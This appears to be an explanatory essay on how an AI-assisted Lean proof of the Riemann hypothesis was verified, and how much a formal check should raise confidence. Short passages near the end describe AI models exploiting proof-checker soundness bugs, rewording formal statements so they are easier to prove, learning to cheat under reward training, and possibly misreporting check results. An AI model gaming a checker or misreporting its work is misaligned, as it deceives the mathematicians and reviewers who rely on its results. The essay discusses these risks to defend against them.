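The Riemann hypothesis has been proved. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, worked on it for months with the company's model Claude, and on 20 November 2026 he released 17,374,215 lines of Lean with a four-page note. According to Fukui, the note explains that Alpöge had not yet mastered the mathematics surrounding the argument and thought it wrong to post an enormous document that nobody could read. Torres reports in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (2026) that written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages. On 21 November the Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof as correct, although nobody had read it through.

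They used four questions from Xena Project's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), which Kevin Buzzard had posted eight days earlier as a guide to judging Lean proofs, especially those by AI systems. The first is whether the formal statement means the same as the theorem mathematicians have in mind. The others are whether Lean can compile the files, whether they really prove that statement, and whether the proof relies on a bug in the kernel.

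### Reading the statement

No program can answer the first question alone. Someone who knows both the mathematics and Lean reads the formal statement, with the definitions behind it, and judges whether it says what mathematicians mean. This guards against a valid proof of the wrong theorem. Here is Mathlib's statement of the Riemann hypothesis, rearranged and with comments added:

```
∀ s : ℂ,                          -- for every complex number s,
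  riemannZeta s = 0 →             -- if zeta is 0 at s,
  (¬∃ n : ℕ, s = -2 * (n + 1)) →  -- and s is not -2, -4, -6, ...,
  s ≠ 1 →                         -- and s is not 1,
  s.re = 1 / 2                    -- then the real part of s is 1/2
```

Without the third line the statement would be false, because zeta is 0 at −2. The condition `s ≠ 1` excludes the point 1, where zeta has a junk value. Experts had checked all of this before the proof existed.

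The archive also proves four other statements. One repeats the Riemann hypothesis, and three extend it to Dirichlet L-functions, relatives of the zeta function that describe the primes in sequences such as 3, 7, 11, 15, 19. These statements were written for the release, so they had not had years of scrutiny. Artificial Wasteland's *The Twenty Lines* counts nineteen lines of statement in all and tests the effect of changing a clause. Two of the statements require the real part of s to be greater than 0. Both would be false if the condition were "at least 0", because some L-functions have zeros with real part 0.

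A mistake that makes a statement false is the less dangerous kind, since a sound kernel will not accept a proof of it. Buzzard relies on this when he discusses the classification of the finite simple groups, which the company Axiom has also formalised. The theorem's meaning depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions, including those of the sporadic groups, which belong to no family. Buzzard has met nobody who claims to have checked the sporadic groups carefully. He thinks by far the best evidence for the statement is that Axiom's system proved it.

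That evidence counts against only some mistakes. If a definition described the wrong group, the right one would be missing from the list and the classification would be false. But if a definition were so broad that it included every kind of group, the theorem would be easier to prove, and the proof would not reveal the mistake.

Sometimes the Lean code does not state the paper's main theorem. Buzzard says this is true of about 38 of the 290 results in OpenAI's October release that came with Lean code. One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a question in algebra open since 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean code is only a corollary from the paper. OpenAI had not claimed that the Lean code proved more than this, but a reader who sees "checked in Lean" beside the paper could easily assume that the proof of the conjecture had been checked.

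### Compiling the code

To answer the second question, someone gives the source files to Lean, which either produces compiled files or reports errors. A successful build rules out missing files and steps that do not work. Checking the list of axioms then rules out a hidden `sorry`.

Checking a very large proof takes unusual equipment. When Anthropic asked Buzzard to look at its thirteen-million-line proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, his computer ran out of memory. He told the company that he could make no claims about the proof until he had seen it compile, and Anthropic gave him temporary access to a machine with 96 cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. He had already put the files in a sandbox, which limits what a program can access, in case compiling them deleted everything on the machine.

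Andrew Sutherland, a number theorist at MIT, compiled the Riemann archive on the day it was released. In *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026), he records that all 175,187 files compiled without an error and that the five theorems depend only on the three standard axioms. The archive declared no axioms of its own. Sutherland also compared his copy of Mathlib with the official one, and all 8,322 files matched byte for byte. The match rules out a doctored library in which `riemannZeta` is defined differently to make the theorems easier to prove.

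### Comparing the theorem with the library's statement

The third question is necessary because a hostile file could give a new meaning to a familiar name, such as `RiemannHypothesis` in the archive's main theorem, `riemannHypothesis : RiemannHypothesis`. Comparator therefore compares what the kernel receives rather than the displayed text. Someone other than the prover writes a *challenge*, a short file that imports only Mathlib and states the theorem with `sorry` in place of a proof. An export program converts the challenge and the submitted proof into data files in the kernel's terms, and comparator checks that the statement and its definitions are the same in both.

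The community wrote the challenge for the Riemann hypothesis. The Lean and Mathlib communities reported that two independent tools, comparator and a comparison mode in con-leche, confirmed that the archive proves exactly Mathlib's statement. According to Sutherland's log, con-leche's comparison accepted 51,692 declarations (definitions, theorems and other named items) in the challenge alone, which indicates how much mathematics underlies the challenge's few lines.

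### Replaying the proof through several checkers

The fourth question concerns soundness bugs. The exported proof is a file of about 62 gigabytes. A checker reads it, rebuilds each declaration in order, and accepts or rejects the result. If several checkers accept the proof, a bug that only one of them has can't be the reason they all did.

The export also protects the checker from the proof's author. Lean can replay its compiled files directly, but the Lean Language Reference warns that the replay tool does not validate their format, so an attacker could craft a damaged file to mislead it. The export contains only data and no code, and comparator validates its format before checking the proof.

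Michael Rubinstein, a number theorist at Waterloo, ran his own checks and published the results in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026). In his run, nanoda checked 1,484,729 declarations and found no errors. In Sutherland's run, Con-leche accepted 1,468,418. The totals differ, presumably because the programs count declarations slightly differently.

Some of Sutherland's runs failed at first. The versions of con-leche and con-ron supplied with Lean 4.36.0 declined the proof because they did not support one of its data types, but a newer con-leche accepted it. Lean4lean reached its default step limit on five files and passed them once Sutherland raised the limit. No checker had found a mistake in any of these cases. Publishing the failed runs was still useful, because a log showing only successes would leave readers wondering how many attempts he had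 left out.

The proof used Lean 4.33.1, which already contained the August repairs to the kernel. The main events took two weeks, with most of the checking on a single day:

| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 12 November | Buzzard posts the four questions |
| 20 November, 16:43 | Sutherland's build of the archive finishes |
| About 18:17 | Lean's kernel has replayed all 175,187 compiled files |
| 19:05 | Nanoda accepts the exported proof |
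| 21:19 | Con-leche accepts it and confirms the five statements |
| About 21:55 | Lean4lean finishes the compiled files |
| 21 November, 13:55 | The Lean and Mathlib communities certify the proof |
| 25 November | Luke Sernau of Anthropic, with colleagues and Claude, posts a much shorter version |
| 26 November | Rubinstein's checks of the shorter version finish without errors |

The compact edition of the shorter proof has about 76,000 lines of code in 794 files. In Rubinstein's run, comparator took five hours and all six of its kernels accepted the proof. The six are not fully independent, because two are builds of the official kernel and two of the others derive from existing checkers. The rewriting is also some evidence for the proof. If the kernel had wrongly accepted the original because of a rare coincidence in one of the proof's steps, that coincidence would probably not have survived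 when Claude and its collaborators rewrote the proof at less than a hundredth of the length.

The shorter proof uses a later version of Mathlib, in which the main definitions are the same but some of the definitions they depend on have changed. Artificial Wasteland quotes Sutherland's admission that nobody had formally checked that the two versions of the statements are equivalent. This doesn't affect the original proof, which has passed its own checks.

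### What one person can check

A layperson can do a surprising amount of this. *The Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, as a treemap*, an online map by pengowray, displays the two files that contain the whole claim and lets visitors open any of the other 175,185. Someone with a little mathematics can follow the commented statement above and look up unfamiliar terms.

They can also run a checker without knowing any number theory. Sutherland's page offers the exported proof as a 7.7-gigabyte download, with digital fingerprints and the commands to type. Con-leche needs about 50 gigabytes of memory and takes under four minutes on a machine that can run 64 threads at once. Few people own such a machine, but anyone can rent one by the hour. A sceptic could also introduce an error into one step in the proof file and see whether the checker rejects it.

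They will still rely on number theorists to say whether Mathlib defines the zeta function correctly, on programmers to say whether the checkers work, and on logicians to say whether the rules are consistent. Benjamin Friedman, a mathematician in Montreal, writes in *Human skepticism and formal verification* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026) that he believes Lean-checked claims but that this is "basically an appeal to authority". By his standard, he does not *know* that OpenAI's results are true until he has studied them and convinced himself.

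Friedman is right about where most people's belief comes from. But relying on a formal proof in this way differs from taking a referee's word, because the people who vouch for the definition of zeta did not write the proof, and the people who wrote the checkers did not choose the theorem. A reader who distrusts any of these people can examine their part alone.

One small audit suggests that a reader should first check whether the description of a proof matches what was proved. *The Footprint Moved* reports that the website Artificial Wasteland asked Buzzard's questions about the 26 Lean files behind its own pages. Six kernels accepted every file, but two files no longer compiled with the newest version of Lean. Thirteen statements on the pages claimed more than the files proved, which a kernel could not catch because it does not check descriptions. This is only one site checking its own work.

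### Why many checks are better than one announcement

If Anthropic alone had reported that the proof passed, readers would have had to trust that the company had not made a mistake, used the wrong files or exaggerated. Public checks remove most of that worry. According to the Lean and Mathlib communities, dozens of people compiled the archive and reproduced the same export file. The matching files are better evidence than dozens of separate reports that "the proof" compiled, because they show that everyone built the same thing.

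Many of those who looked would also have been glad to find a fault, since refuting the most famous proof of the century would make anyone's reputation. People followed up small suspicions. When a Hacker News commenter reported that nothing referred to 204 of the archive's files, pengowray checked the links between files and found that every file except the last is imported by at least one other, though the commenter may have meant something else.

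Checking a proof on a second computer rules out a hardware fault or a tampered machine, but checking it on a hundredth adds almost no confidence. After the first few successful runs, using a different checker or having another expert read the statement helps more than running the same program again.

Claude was also involved in several of these supposedly separate checks. It helped to find and write the proof, it wrote con-leche, and both Sutherland and Rubinstein ran their checks with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. Claude could have misreported a result to both of them, though there is no sign that it did. The published commands are short enough for a person to type. A reader who wants evidence that does not go through Claude can run nanoda themselves, since Chris Bailey wrote that checker before this work began.

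After these checks, the Riemann hypothesis is very unlikely to be false. Any remaining error would have to be in a much-studied definition, in the logic itself, or in several checkers at once.

### What human readers added

Six months earlier, mathematicians had worked through another AI model's argument, and in that case their reading contributed a great deal.

In 1946 Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among n points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. Points spaced one unit apart along a line give n − 1 pairs, and a suitably scaled square grid gives slightly more. He conjectured that no arrangement does much better, and that for any positive ε the number of pairs stays below n^(1+ε) once n is large enough. On 20 May 2026 OpenAI announced that one of its models had found an infinite family of arrangements with more than n^(1+ε) pairs for some fixed positive ε.

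Unlike OpenAI's later releases, that announcement had no Lean certificate. But on the same day Noga Alon, Timothy Gowers and three other mathematicians posted what they called a "short, digested, human-verified version" of the argument. Kallel and El Louadi recount that the five traced its main ideas to earlier work, and that one of them, Will Sawin, later found an explicit constant. Nearly all of the public's reason to believe the result came from human reading. The five also rewrote the argument in their own terms, which is a more demanding test than reading it and finding nothing wrong.

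For the Riemann hypothesis, human readers could add much less to confidence that it is true, because Lean had excluded faulty steps and the statement was already in a library that many experts had examined. Human reading might also have been unreliable. On the day of Alpöge's release, Ravi Vakil of Stanford posted a 940-page draft proof of the generalised hypothesis, which Alessandro Masullo had written without AI. Torres recounts that Brian Conrad, another expert, had already spent months on the draft. About eight hours after the posting, Vakil announced that readers had used AI models to find problems in it. The draft may be repairable, but months of expert attention had not settled whether it was right, whereas Lean verified Alpöge's proof in a day.

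People have been slower to understand the proof. Terence Tao ranked three AI-assisted results announced that day by how far people had digested them, and put this one last because it existed only in Lean. In *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, the philosophers De Toffoli and Duede define a proof as something people can share and gain insight from, so they don't count Alpöge's archive as one. Their objection is about what to call a proof and gives no reason to doubt the theorem.

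Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026) reports that experts worked through an AI proof of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis in October, which gave people a partial starting point. This hypothesis is weaker than the Riemann hypothesis because it only keeps the zeros a fixed distance from the line where the real part is 1, and doesn't require them all to lie on the line where it is ½.

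The outline of the November proof is also becoming clear. *How the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis is put together* (nasqret, 2026), an illustrated guide, divides it into 14 components. The hard part is proving an upper bound on certain weighted sums over primes that holds throughout long ranges of numbers. If zeta had a zero with real part greater than ½, these sums would eventually exceed the bound, so it has none. The zeros that the hypothesis concerns are symmetric about the line with real part ½, so none has real part less than ½ either. Lean has separately checked the deduction of the theorem from the bound, so a mathematician can study that deduction first and take the bound as given.

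The bound draws on much of modern number theory, and nobody has yet written out its proof for people to read. Rubinstein's working guide, written with the help of three companies' AI models, had reached 265 pages by 22 November. It reduces the bound to thirteen hypotheses and does not fully prove any of them. As Bastounis and colleagues warn about written proofs in general, Lean's acceptance of the archive does not show that such a guide is correct, and an error in the guide would not be evidence against the theorem.

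## How far a formal result should move a probability

Someone who calls the Riemann hypothesis "very unlikely to be false" could mean that the chance it is false is one in a hundred or one in a million. No single probability suits every formal proof, because confidence in a theorem also depends on how plausible it was beforehand. When the same kernel accepts proofs of two theorems, a reader may have good reason to be nearly certain of the one that was already plausible and still doubt the other.

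### From prior odds to posterior odds

Let T stand for "the intended claim is true". Before any news of a proof, a reader gives T some probability, P(T). Then the reader hears that a proof assistant has accepted a proof. P(accepted | T) is the probability of this news if the claim is true, and P(accepted | not T) is its probability if the claim is false. The definition of conditional probability gives:

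```
P(T | accepted)     = P(accepted | T)     × P(T)     / P(accepted)
P(not T | accepted) = P(accepted | not T) × P(not T) / P(accepted)
```

Dividing the first line by the second removes P(accepted) and leaves:

```
posterior odds = prior odds × P(accepted | T) / P(accepted | not T)
```

Odds are the probability that a claim is true divided by the probability that it is false, so odds of 9 to 1 mean a probability of 90%. The fraction at the end is the *likelihood ratio*, which is how many times more probable the news is if the claim is true than if it is false. Nobody has measured these probabilities for Lean, so the numbers in the examples below are illustrative.

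Suppose a true conjecture has a 0.1 chance of getting an accepted proof and a false one has a 0.0001 chance, which gives a likelihood ratio of 1,000. If most experts believe a conjecture, its prior odds of being true might be 9 to 1. Out of 10,000 such conjectures, on average 900 of the 9,000 true ones and 0.1 of the 1,000 false ones would get accepted proofs. The odds after acceptance are 900 to 0.1, or 9,000 to 1, which leaves about a 0.01% chance that the conjecture is false.

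If the prior odds that a famous conjecture is false are 1 to 10,000, the same ratio raises them only to 1 to 10, so a mistake somewhere in the checking is still ten times as likely as a real disproof. Readers who saw July's disproof of the Collatz conjecture were therefore right to look for a bug in Lean before changing their minds about the conjecture.

The ratio also depends on its numerator, the chance that a true conjecture would have got an accepted proof. If that chance is only 1 in 1,000, and the chance of a false acceptance is still 0.0001, the ratio falls from 1,000 to 10. An acceptance is therefore weaker evidence when a real proof would have been very hard to find. A reader should be warier when a prover with no record of hard results appears to settle a century-old problem, even though the kernel's check does not depend on who wrote the proof.

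### The largest source of error

When a false theorem is accepted, the cause is a misstatement, a fault in the checker or a false report. When each of these is rare, P(accepted | not T) is roughly the sum of their probabilities. Suppose the 0.0001 in the example consists of 80 chances in a million of a misstatement, 10 of a checker fault and 10 of a false report. The table shows what happens as people carry out more checks.

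| Checks so far | Misstatement (per million) | Checker fault (per million) | False report (per million) | Likelihood ratio | Odds on the shocking disproof |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Announcement alone | 80 | 10 | 10 | 1,000 | 1 to 10 |
| A second checker agrees | 80 | 2 | 10 | about 1,090 | 1 to 9.2 |
| Other people repeat the check | 80 | 2 | 1 | about 1,200 | 1 to 8.3 |
| Experts approve the statement | 5 | 2 | 1 | 12,500 | 5 to 4 |

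Together, the second checker and the repeated runs raise the ratio by only a fifth, because they don't reduce the largest term, which is misstatement. Having the experts read the statement first would have quadrupled the ratio. With the misstatement term at 80, the ratio could not exceed 1,250 even with a perfect checker and a perfectly honest report.

This limit applies to proofs of any length. A human author with a one in 10,000 chance of a slip at each step would make about 148 slips over the 1,478,219 items behind the Riemann hypothesis. A kernel's errors don't accumulate this way because it applies the same few thousand lines of code to every item, and if that code has no faults, it makes no errors. But verifying more steps doesn't make the formal statement more likely to match the intended claim. If a false claim has a one in 1,000 chance of being accepted because it was misstated,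 an accepted proof can multiply the odds that the claim is true by at most 1,000.

In *probability a number is prime*, Cook (2010) discusses a much simpler problem with the same limit. The fastest tests for whether a large number is prime have a small chance of passing a composite number. In one widely used test, each round has at most a one in four chance of passing a given composite, so 84 independent rounds bring the calculated chance of error below 1 in 10⁵⁰. Cook doubts that anyone should believe such a figure, because a bug in the program or a stray particle flipping a bit in the computer's memory is far more likely.

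About one in 230 odd 200-digit numbers is prime, so the prior odds that one chosen at random is prime are 1 to 229. If there is one chance in a million that a bug makes the program call a composite number prime, then the odds after the number passes are about 4,400 to 1. These odds are good enough for many purposes, but they are far below 10⁵⁰ to 1, and running another thousand rounds would not improve them.

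An extra axiom can also become the largest source of error. In a discussion among Lean users, Rute (2025) allowed that an author might assume an important earlier result that is too hard to formalise, but warned that "every axiom makes the proof twice as hard to trust". Taken literally, this means ten extra axioms would cancel a likelihood ratio of 1,000. But a single axiom can reduce the ratio by more than a factor of two. Suppose an author assumes a published theorem that has a 1% chance of being false, and the probability of completing the proof is again 0.1, whether or not the theorem is true. This adds 0.001 to the chance of a false acceptance, and the ratio drops from 1,000 to about 90.

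### What a search does to the odds

AI systems often make thousands of attempts at a problem, and readers usually hear about the one that worked. If each of 10,000 attempts has a 1 in 100,000 chance of producing a false acceptance, the chance of at least one false acceptance is 1 − (1 − 0.00001)^10,000, or nearly 10%. The likelihood ratio is therefore at most about 10.5, even if a true claim were certain to get a proof. A ratio of 10.5 would raise the odds of the widely believed conjecture from 9:1 to about 95:1, and the probability of the shocking disproof from 1 in 10,000 to about 1 in 950.

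This calculation assumes that the attempts are independent. They are not independent when the risk comes from a fault in a kernel or a fixed statement, because the fault is present for every attempt or for none. Suppose there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that a usable loophole exists, and that each attempt has a 1% chance of finding it if it does. The chance of a false acceptance per attempt is again 1 in 100,000. After 10,000 attempts, the search would almost certainly have found any loophole, but the total chance of a false acceptance is still only 1 in 1,000.

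The higher figure becomes realistic if the system can change the statement. If a model writes its own formal version of a problem, fails to prove it and tries another wording, each new wording could contain a mistake that makes the statement easier to prove. Fixing the statement before the search begins prevents this, which matters more when there are many attempts.

If a model is good enough at finding soundness bugs in a proof checker, the number of attempts hardly matters. De Moura, quoted on Openwall, says that "AIs are really good at exploiting soundness bugs in the kernels". An honest author would almost never hit such a bug by chance, but a model searching for one may find it on its first run. With such a model, the chance of a false acceptance approaches the chance that an exploitable bug exists. A reader who doesn't know which kind of author produced a proof has to allow for both.

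### What a second checker adds

The chance that two checkers both wrongly accept a proof is the first checker's error rate multiplied by the chance that the second also errs when the first has. Suppose each has a one in 100,000 chance of wrongly accepting a proof. If their mistakes were independent, both would accept it once in 10 billion times. If they share one fault in five, the second errs in about 20% of the cases where the first does, so adding it reduces the error rate only fivefold, to one in 500,000, instead of 100,000-fold.

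One in five is also how often an up-to-date version of nanoda would have failed to stop a false proof in the five cases from July and August. The table above uses this figure to cut the checker term from 10 to 2. But the sample is small, and it is unrepresentative because people found those bugs by looking for weaknesses in the official kernel. The rate could be quite different for bugs that nobody has found.

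A deliberate attacker can also exploit faults that the checkers do not share. The Collatz disproof, for example, used a separate fault in each of two checkers. An attacker who can combine faults in this way can fool both checkers if each has a suitable fault. If each checker independently had a 50% chance of having one, two checkers would both be vulnerable 25% of the time, and five would all be vulnerable about 3% of the time. The danger is lower than these figures suggest if the faults cannot be combined in a single proof.

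Adding more checkers does not help with a misstatement, which needs a different kind of check. Cook argues that people tend to make different mistakes when writing proofs than when writing programs, so a program with both a proof and successful tests is more likely to be right. He adds that a numerical demonstration makes a theoretical result more believable. For a formal statement, sanity lemmas serve as the tests.

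A second proof can help too, if its author wrote a separate statement. For both OpenAI and Zhou to be wrong about Connes's conjecture, OpenAI's formal definitions and Zhou's written argument would each have to contain a mistake. Running five more checkers on OpenAI's proof would not have protected against a mistake in its definitions.

### When the argument itself may be wrong

Scientists face the same problem when they calculate the risk of a disaster. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, imagine a report that puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion. The calculation gives the chance *if the report's argument is sound*, and a reader has to allow for the possibility that it isn't. With X for the catastrophe and A for "the argument is sound", the full probability is:

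```
P(X) = P(X | A) P(A) + P(X | not A) P(not A)
```

In one example, a report puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion. Its argument has a one in 1,000 chance of being flawed, and if it is, the catastrophe has a one in 1,000 chance of happening. The chance that the argument is flawed and the catastrophe happens is then one in a million, a thousand times the report's figure. If the catastrophe did happen, a flawed argument would be a far more likely explanation than a one-in-a-billion accident.

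Ord and colleagues applied this to a safety analysis of a particle collider at Brookhaven. The analysis used about 30 steps to put the chance of producing a dangerous form of matter below two in a billion per year. If each step had a one in 10,000 chance of error, the whole argument would have a 0.3% chance of being flawed. It did have a flaw. After the collider had been running for five years, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed out that the Earth's survival is weak evidence of safety, because nobody would be around to observe its destruction. When they corrected for this, they still found a risk below one in a trillion per year.

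To use the formula for a theorem, let X be "the claim is false" and let A include the requirement that the formal statement is faithful. A sound proof leaves no chance that the claim is false, so the first term is zero. The probability that the claim is false is then the chance that the check was faulty, multiplied by the chance that the claim is false if the check was faulty.

This gives the same answer as the odds. The 10,000 widely believed conjectures produced about 900 acceptances. If faults affect true and false claims equally, one of these acceptances comes from a faulty check, and that claim still has a nine in ten chance of being true. The chance that an accepted claim is false is therefore one in 900 times one in ten, or one in 9,000. The formula also shows that a claim can be true even if its proof is faulty. A faulty proof returns readers to their earlier probability, which was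 90% for the believed conjecture and almost zero for the shocking disproof.

Ord and colleagues separate an argument into three parts: the theory, the model derived from it and the calculation. If each is right 99% of the time, the whole argument is sound about 97% of the time. Even a perfect formal proof of the calculation would raise that to only 98%. They consider the objection that their own argument might be wrong, and reply that this would change little. Even with a 90% chance that readers should take the report at face value, the remaining 10% would put the probability of catastrophe at about one in ten million, still a hundred times the report's figure.

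### How much doubt to add

The formula requires a value for P(not A), and people disagree about how to choose one, including in a long debate on an online forum. Yudkowsky (2008), in *Infinite Certainty*, argues that nobody should give any statement a probability of exactly 1, even 2 + 2 = 4. A probability of 1 means infinite odds, which no evidence can lower. In Cook's example of the opposite extreme, someone who made a 200-digit number by multiplying two 100-digit numbers gives it no chance of being prime, and no test result would change their mind.

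Yudkowsky also proposes a test for high confidence. Someone who is 99.99% sure of a statement should be able to make 10,000 independent statements with equal confidence and be wrong about once. He thinks people would fail this test for claims like "53 is a prime number". His caution has some historical support. According to Gwern, Marin Mersenne believed that 2⁶⁷ − 1 was prime, and no one showed until 1903 that it is 193,707,721 × 761,838,257,287.

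Failing to make 10,000 statements like "53 is prime" without a mistake doesn't show that the first one deserved less confidence. You can verify that 53 is prime by checking that 2, 3, 5 and 7 don't divide it, since any composite number below 64 has a prime factor below 8. Someone who goes on to make thousands of similar claims will get tired and let through 51, which is 3 × 17, but they weren't yet tired when they checked 53.

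The forum member komponisto takes the other side in *Advancing Certainty* (2010), writing that "if you're uncertain, there has to be a reason you're uncertain". Komponisto thinks a vague memory that experts have been wrong before is a poor reason, because people can study the old mistakes and stop making them. The essay asks readers to imagine a computer that applies their model of the world to thousands of cases and prints the verdicts. The computer is easier to trust than a person making thousands of judgements because it does not get tired.

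A proof checker is a real machine of this kind. It checks the millionth theorem exactly as it checked the first, which answers much of Yudkowsky's worry about fatigue. But its verdicts are not independent because one fault can affect any number of them, so a checker that has been right about 10,000 ordinary theorems might still fail on the first one written to exploit a fault.

komponisto's idea of learning from mistakes applies only partly to Lean. Repairing a bug makes the kernel safer, and old failures should then count for less. But the discovery also shows that the kernel had a bug that years of use had not revealed, which makes it more likely that others remain. In the summer of 2026 several discoveries came within weeks, so readers had a specific reason to put the checker's error rate higher than they would have in January. The new correctness proofs and public tests are specific reasons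 to lower it again.

Doubt about an argument should not make every unlikely outcome seem likely. Some participants in the debate worried that such doubt would oblige people to buy lottery tickets, since they might have miscalculated the chance of winning. A commenter on *Advancing Certainty* replied that if the calculation is wrong, the earlier expectation should be about right, and lottery tickets are usually a bad buy. Similarly, the chance of a bug in Lean limits how far Lean's acceptance of a proof can raise the odds of the Riemann hypothesis above their earlier level, but it is not evidence that the hypothesis is false.

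### How a theorem can have a probability at all

Standard probability theory does not allow any of these calculations, because it gives every logical truth a probability of 1. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2017) illustrates this with the claim that the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7. If the claim is true, then "1 + 1 = 2" implies it, since any statement implies a logical truth. The theory requires B to be at least as probable as A whenever A implies B, so everyone should be as sure of the digit as they are that 1 + 1 = 2, even without calculating it.

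Philosophers call this requirement *logical omniscience*. By this standard, anyone certain of the axioms of mathematics should have been certain of the Riemann hypothesis since 1859. The prior odds would have been infinite, so a proof could not have raised anyone's confidence, and P(accepted | not T) would have no clear meaning, because it supposes something impossible.

In *Slightly more realistic personal probability* (1967), the philosopher Ian Hacking objected that this requirement would oblige a person betting on a remote digit of π to compute it, even if the computing cost more than the prize. The usual defence of the theory is that anyone who breaks its rules will accept a set of bets that is certain to lose. But when the rule concerns a digit of π, the opponent can be sure of winning only by knowing the digit, so the person loses because they haven't done a calculation, which doesn't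 make them irrational.

Hacking's solution is to ask what is possible *as far as the person knows*. Only the implications people know about constrain their probabilities, so they may treat a statement as uncertain until they know that it follows from what they accept. This gives the odds formula a meaning. A reader who cannot follow the Riemann archive does not know that the axioms imply the theorem, so may start at 90% and treat the kernel's acceptance as evidence.

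Many papers prove results that assume the Riemann hypothesis. A reader who gives the hypothesis a probability of 99.99% and knows that it implies such a result must give the result at least 99.99% too. If the reader is relying on a paper for the implication, they should also allow for errors in the paper. Those errors could easily be the larger source of doubt, since few of these papers have formal proofs.

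Hacking's approach permits uncertainty about theorems but doesn't specify how much is reasonable. Garrabrant and colleagues try to supply a standard, which requires, among other things, that a reasoner with no better information about a mathematical claim set its probability to the rate at which similar claims are true. For example, the probability that a distant digit of π is 7 should be 10%. The prior of 9 to 1 for a widely believed conjecture is the same kind of judgement, although it is much harder to tell which conjectures are similar.

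*Logical Induction* (2016) introduced the full theory, which treats a reasoner's probabilities as prices in a market. A share in a statement pays $1 if the statement is true and nothing if it is false, so a price of 50 cents means a probability of 50%. In the background, a slow process proves more and more theorems. Traders, which are simple programs with limited computing time, look for patterns in the prices. The reasoner is a *logical inductor* if no trader can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited loss.

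This condition forces the prices to reflect patterns before anyone has proved the statements. Suppose a fast program endlessly lists theorems that each take far longer to prove than to write down. If the prices stayed well below $1, a trader could keep buying shares and collect the money whenever the proofs arrived. To prevent this, the prices must approach $1 for later theorems on the list. Garrabrant and colleagues compare this to the mathematician G. H. Hardy, who, after confirming enough of Srinivasa Ramanujan's unproved claims, could begin to trust new ones he couldn't verify.

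When readers cannot follow the results of an AI prover or checker, a long record of confirmed results is a rational basis for believing the next one. The theory of logical induction still rules out total certainty without proof, because in the limit a logical inductor gives a probability of 1 only to statements that the background theory proves.

The theory is less useful as a guide to actual numbers. Its guarantees concern what happens eventually, and Garrabrant and colleagues concede that "eventually" could be a very long time and that their algorithm uses its resources inefficiently. *Logical Induction* compares it with Ray Solomonoff's theory of prediction, an ideal that no computer can carry out, rather than with practical methods. The result about prices approaching $1 also requires *every* item on the list to be a theorem. If a prover begins to exploit a bug after years of valid proofs,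 its record no longer meets that condition. So the theory supports treating a checker's record as evidence, but does not determine whether the likelihood ratio for a particular proof should be 1,000 or 100,000.

### A bet on Lean

In 2026 two specialists in formal methods bet $256, payable to a charity of the winner's choice, on whether a flawed AI-generated Lean proof would fool experts within a year. To count, the proof must pass comparator, and at least two experienced Lean programmers must spend time discussing it on the community's message board. It must then take at least 48 hours for anyone to discover that the proof exploits a bug or that its statement is subtly wrong.

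The person betting that this will happen has a background in computer security. He expects AI companies to train models by rewarding them for proofs that Lean accepts, and notes that such training has repeatedly taught models to cheat. His opponent, a Lean programmer, also expects more soundness bugs and more cheating, but thinks the community would expose a false proof in time, because investigators can safely examine an exported proof in many different ways.

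Equal stakes show only that one bettor puts the chance above 50% and the other below it. Even that is weak evidence, because the sum is small and both wanted to draw attention to the problem. When there are many proofs, a 50% chance of at least one such event in a year also implies a much lower chance that any given proof is flawed. If 200 AI-generated proofs a year met the other conditions, it would imply a failure rate of about one in 290. With 1,000 proofs, the rate would be about one in 1,440.

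This would also not be the rate of false acceptances, because the bet excludes false proofs that someone exposes within a day and those that nobody ever exposes. The Lean programmer also admits to having thought little about misleading statements, which may be the largest source of error.

The 48-hour condition suggests that readers can gain evidence by waiting. Suppose experts would expose 80% of false acceptances of a famous result within two weeks. A true result always survives the two weeks and a false one survives 20% of the time, so survival multiplies the odds that the result is true by five. The odds would rise from 1:10 to 1:2 for the shocking disproof, and from 9,000:1 to 45,000:1 for the believed conjecture. Waiting provides no evidence if nobody is examining the result, as is usual for a minor lemma in a large library.

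## What verified software has got wrong

A proof about software is useful only if its mathematical model matches a real machine, which isn't true of a proof about numbers. Researchers have spent years looking for faults in verified software, and their findings show how often and where the model and the machine fail to match.

### Fetzer's argument and the replies

The philosopher James Fetzer thought that program verification could not succeed because a proof covers only a model of the machine, not the machine itself. *Program verification* (1988) distinguishes algorithms from programs. A proof can settle what an algorithm does because an algorithm is a logical structure, but a program in a computer's memory causes physical events, and people learn how physical things behave by observing them. For example, a proof that a program adds correctly cannot stop a worn-out memory chip from returning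 a wrong digit. Fetzer concluded that a completely reliable way of guaranteeing a program's performance is "not even a theoretical possibility".

People who worked on verification were furious. *Editorial Process Verification*, a letter to the magazine that had printed the article, accused Fetzer of misrepresenting their aims, since they had never set out to give an absolute guarantee. Paulson (2025) notes in *The philosophical problem of induction, and the problem of Fetzer* that a proof about a secure system usually assumes that nobody can break the encryption, and that somebody has to deal with every such assumption, but not necessarily by proving it.

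Other engineers rely on mathematics in the same way. Murray and van Oorschot note that civil engineers calculate what load a bridge will bear, yet nobody describes the bridge as "proved" safe. Tests depend on assumptions too. Someone who tests a program with random inputs can conclude that it is safe only by assuming that it will never reach an untested state in use, and any substantial program almost certainly will.

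Fetzer was right that a proof alone guarantees nothing about a physical machine. It can still be strong evidence, depending on how often its assumptions fail, which people can investigate. His warning was also useful because the word "verified" misleads people. In February 2018 Murray and van Oorschot counted over 8,300 web pages that mentioned seL4, the verified operating-system core, alongside terms such as "unhackable" or "zero bugs". The project's own FAQ explained that its proofs guarantee no such thing.

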